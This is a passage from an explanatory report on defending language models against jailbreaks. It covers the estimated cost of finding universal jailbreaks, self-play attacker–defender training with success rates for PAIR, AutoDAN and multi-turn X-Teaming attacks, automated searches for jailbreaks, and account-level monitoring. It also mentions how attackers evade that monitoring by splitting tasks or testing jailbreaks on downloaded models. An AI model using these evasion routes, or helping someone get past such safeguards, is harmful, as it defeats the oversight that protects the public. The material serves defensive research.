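All of these figures measure the time to a first jailbreak, but the time to the next one after a patch matters more here. The defender is gaining if the second jailbreak takes 14 hours and the third takes 28, but losing if each new one takes an hour because the attacker only has to modify the last, however long the first took. The UK institute may have such data, since it has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic through rounds of finding, reporting and fixing attacks, but its published figures don't include it.

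The same effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. In July 2026, the researchers used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

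| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every subject tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The higher figures apply only to an attacker who uses this toolkit. The UK institute's experts broke Fable 5 with their own methods, and for some models FAR.AI found ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it assumed a skilled attacker. Even a cost of $14,000 would not deter a government or a well-funded criminal group, but it could stop many of the people who would have spent $58.

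### Training against an attacker that learns

Developers can try to simulate many rounds of attack and defence before release. *Ares* (2022) modelled an attacker and a defender as two learning agents with opposing goals, mainly to make tests of machine learning defences more realistic. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar contest to train the defender.

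They begin with a theoretical argument. An attacker π_A writes a prompt y_A, a defender π_D writes a reply y_D, and a reward model r scores the pair between −1 and 1. The attacker wants a low score and the defender a high one:

min over π_A of max over π_D of E [ r(y_A, y_D) ]

A harmful reply scores below 0 and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. At such an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0. The reasoning is short:

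1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0.
2. If some prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average below 0.
3. The attacker would then be better off, so the two sides could not have been at equilibrium.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may appear. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Safety is also defined by the reward model's score, so the theorem doesn't cover harmful replies that the reward model wrongly scores as safe. And if the defender's replies vary at random, the argument limits only the average score for each prompt. A prompt with a good average could still produce an occasional harmful reply, and a persistent attacker would eventually get it.

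In the experiments, a single model acted as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrote harmful requests to look innocent and made harmless requests look dangerous. As the defender, it lost points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, so it could not score well by refusing everything. Some versions also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

Training an attacker against a changing defender produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. When they trained the two together, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Joint training also helped the defender. On one collection of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model originally failed 74% of the time. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51%, and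 joint training reduced it to 37%. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, however, the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

Attackers that adapted to the finished model were harder to stop. The table shows their percentage success rates before and after joint training. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt, AutoDAN optimises a prompt automatically, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns.

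| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Multi-turn attacks still worked most of the time, perhaps because the training game has only one prompt and one reply. Joint training seems to prepare a model for the kinds of attack its training opponent can make, much as adversarial training prepares an image classifier for the alterations in its training set.

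Joint training without the ordinary conversations cut the 14-billion-parameter model's failure rate on the disguised requests further, to 27%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 36.9 to 21.0. With the conversations included, the model scored 38.1.

OpenAI has applied a related idea to a commercial model. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* that the company built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection.

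### Searching faster than the attackers

Automated search can also find jailbreaks for the developer to patch before outsiders discover them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching throughout the model's deployment. If such a search finds a share s of the attacks that outsiders would otherwise have found, the rate of new attacks falls from λ to λ(1 − s). With s = 0.8, the rate falls from 3 a month to 0.6. If each patch takes 3 days, the chance that none of these attacks is unpatched at a given moment rises from 74% to 94%.

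The value of s depends on whether the developer looks for the same kinds of jailbreak as its attackers. The developer has more computing power than most attackers, knows its own safeguards and can test thousands of prompts without risking a ban. But an automated attacker used for this testing may keep finding the same kinds of jailbreak, as the one trained against a fixed defender did. The UK institute found its jailbreaks in models that the companies had already tested extensively.

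OpenAI combines this search with regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods still fail, and has a team that responds to new reports around the clock (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold. *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, adds that the company ran new rounds of automated attacks to check the improvement.

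These refusal rates are for the model without its guards. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's toolkit despite refusing only 59% of OpenAI's jailbreaks, presumably because separate classifiers caught many of the others. An attacker therefore has to get past several defenses at once. But OpenAI has not said how long Astra's refusals hold up against someone who keeps changing the attack.

A developer can also make it harder to search for jailbreaks. FAR.AI needed several hundred thousand prompts to test four models, and a search on that scale leaves many entries in a company's logs. If a company closed each account after an average of 100 blocked attempts, an attack that took 50,000 attempts would use up 500 accounts. This hinders automated attacks in particular, since a skilled person may need far fewer attempts.

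Because many flagged users are innocent, OpenAI has a measure short of closing their accounts. For accounts it considers higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitoring system checks several conversations together, which makes it harder for an attacker to split a job into innocent-looking pieces. A user flagged by mistake loses some answers instead of the whole account. Neither measure can detect an attacker who develops a jailbreak on a downloaded model and tries it on the hosted one only when it is ready.

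### Models that nobody can patch

An attacker can also avoid a well-defended model and use another. If four companies each have λW = 0.1 and face separate attacks, the chance that none of their models is open is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If one of them patches so slowly that its λW is 2, the chance falls to 10%, and the other three can do almost nothing to raise it. FAR.AI's prices suggest that the real market is about this uneven. The weak model matters only if it is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. According to Anthropic, several were in the Amazon case.

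Grok's developer could patch its model quickly. FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found and that other companies use them. But with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a patch reaches only the people who choose to install it. Everyone else can keep the old copy and cheaply remove its trained refusals. In the simple model, W then has no upper limit, so the number of open attacks can only grow.

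Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays near 4 to 7 months, even perfect patching of a closed model would keep a given level of hacking ability from attackers for only about half a year.

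The institute calls this kind of delay an adaptation buffer. For hacking, it gives defenders time to use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have an equally capable model of their own. Half a year could be enough to fix a web browser but is probably too short to replace the control systems of a power grid. The delay also varies by subject, because a model that matches last year's leaders on average may still lack a particular dangerous skill.

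The most promising protection for open models comes before release, when developers can leave certain harmful material out of the training data so that the model knows less that a jailbreak could expose. The institute reports early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.
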